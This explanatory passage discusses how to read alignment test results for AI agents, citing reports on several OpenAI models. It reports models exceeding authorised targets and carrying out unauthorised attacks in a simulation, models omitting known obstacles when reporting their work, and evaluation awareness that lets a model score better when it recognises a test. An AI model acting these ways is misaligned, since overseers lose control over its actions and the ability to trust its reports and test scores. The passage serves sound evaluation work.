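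A good result on one test of whether an agent stays within its authorised limits is weak evidence that it will do so elsewhere. In an OpenAI test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Because the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, a developer who relied on either test alone could reject the wrong model. The 0% score is also hard to interpret without the number of trials.

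Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model for more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards wanted behaviour. OpenAI thus rejected the candidate but left open the possibility of repairing it, much as a developer might keep a fragile classifier to improve later.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not connect it with the retained base, so its release doesn't show that a repair worked. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the reasons for holding back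 GPT-6.1, although the two models' rates can't be compared from the reports. OpenAI therefore did not require the new model to match GPT-6 Astra on every measure of honesty before releasing it.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared to recognise that it was being tested more often than GPT-6 Astra did, a behaviour called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score can meet a required minimum that its behaviour in real use would not. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. A developer can reduce it by testing agents on tasks that closely resemble real work, and by checking the logs of a limited trial before giving the chosen agent wider access.
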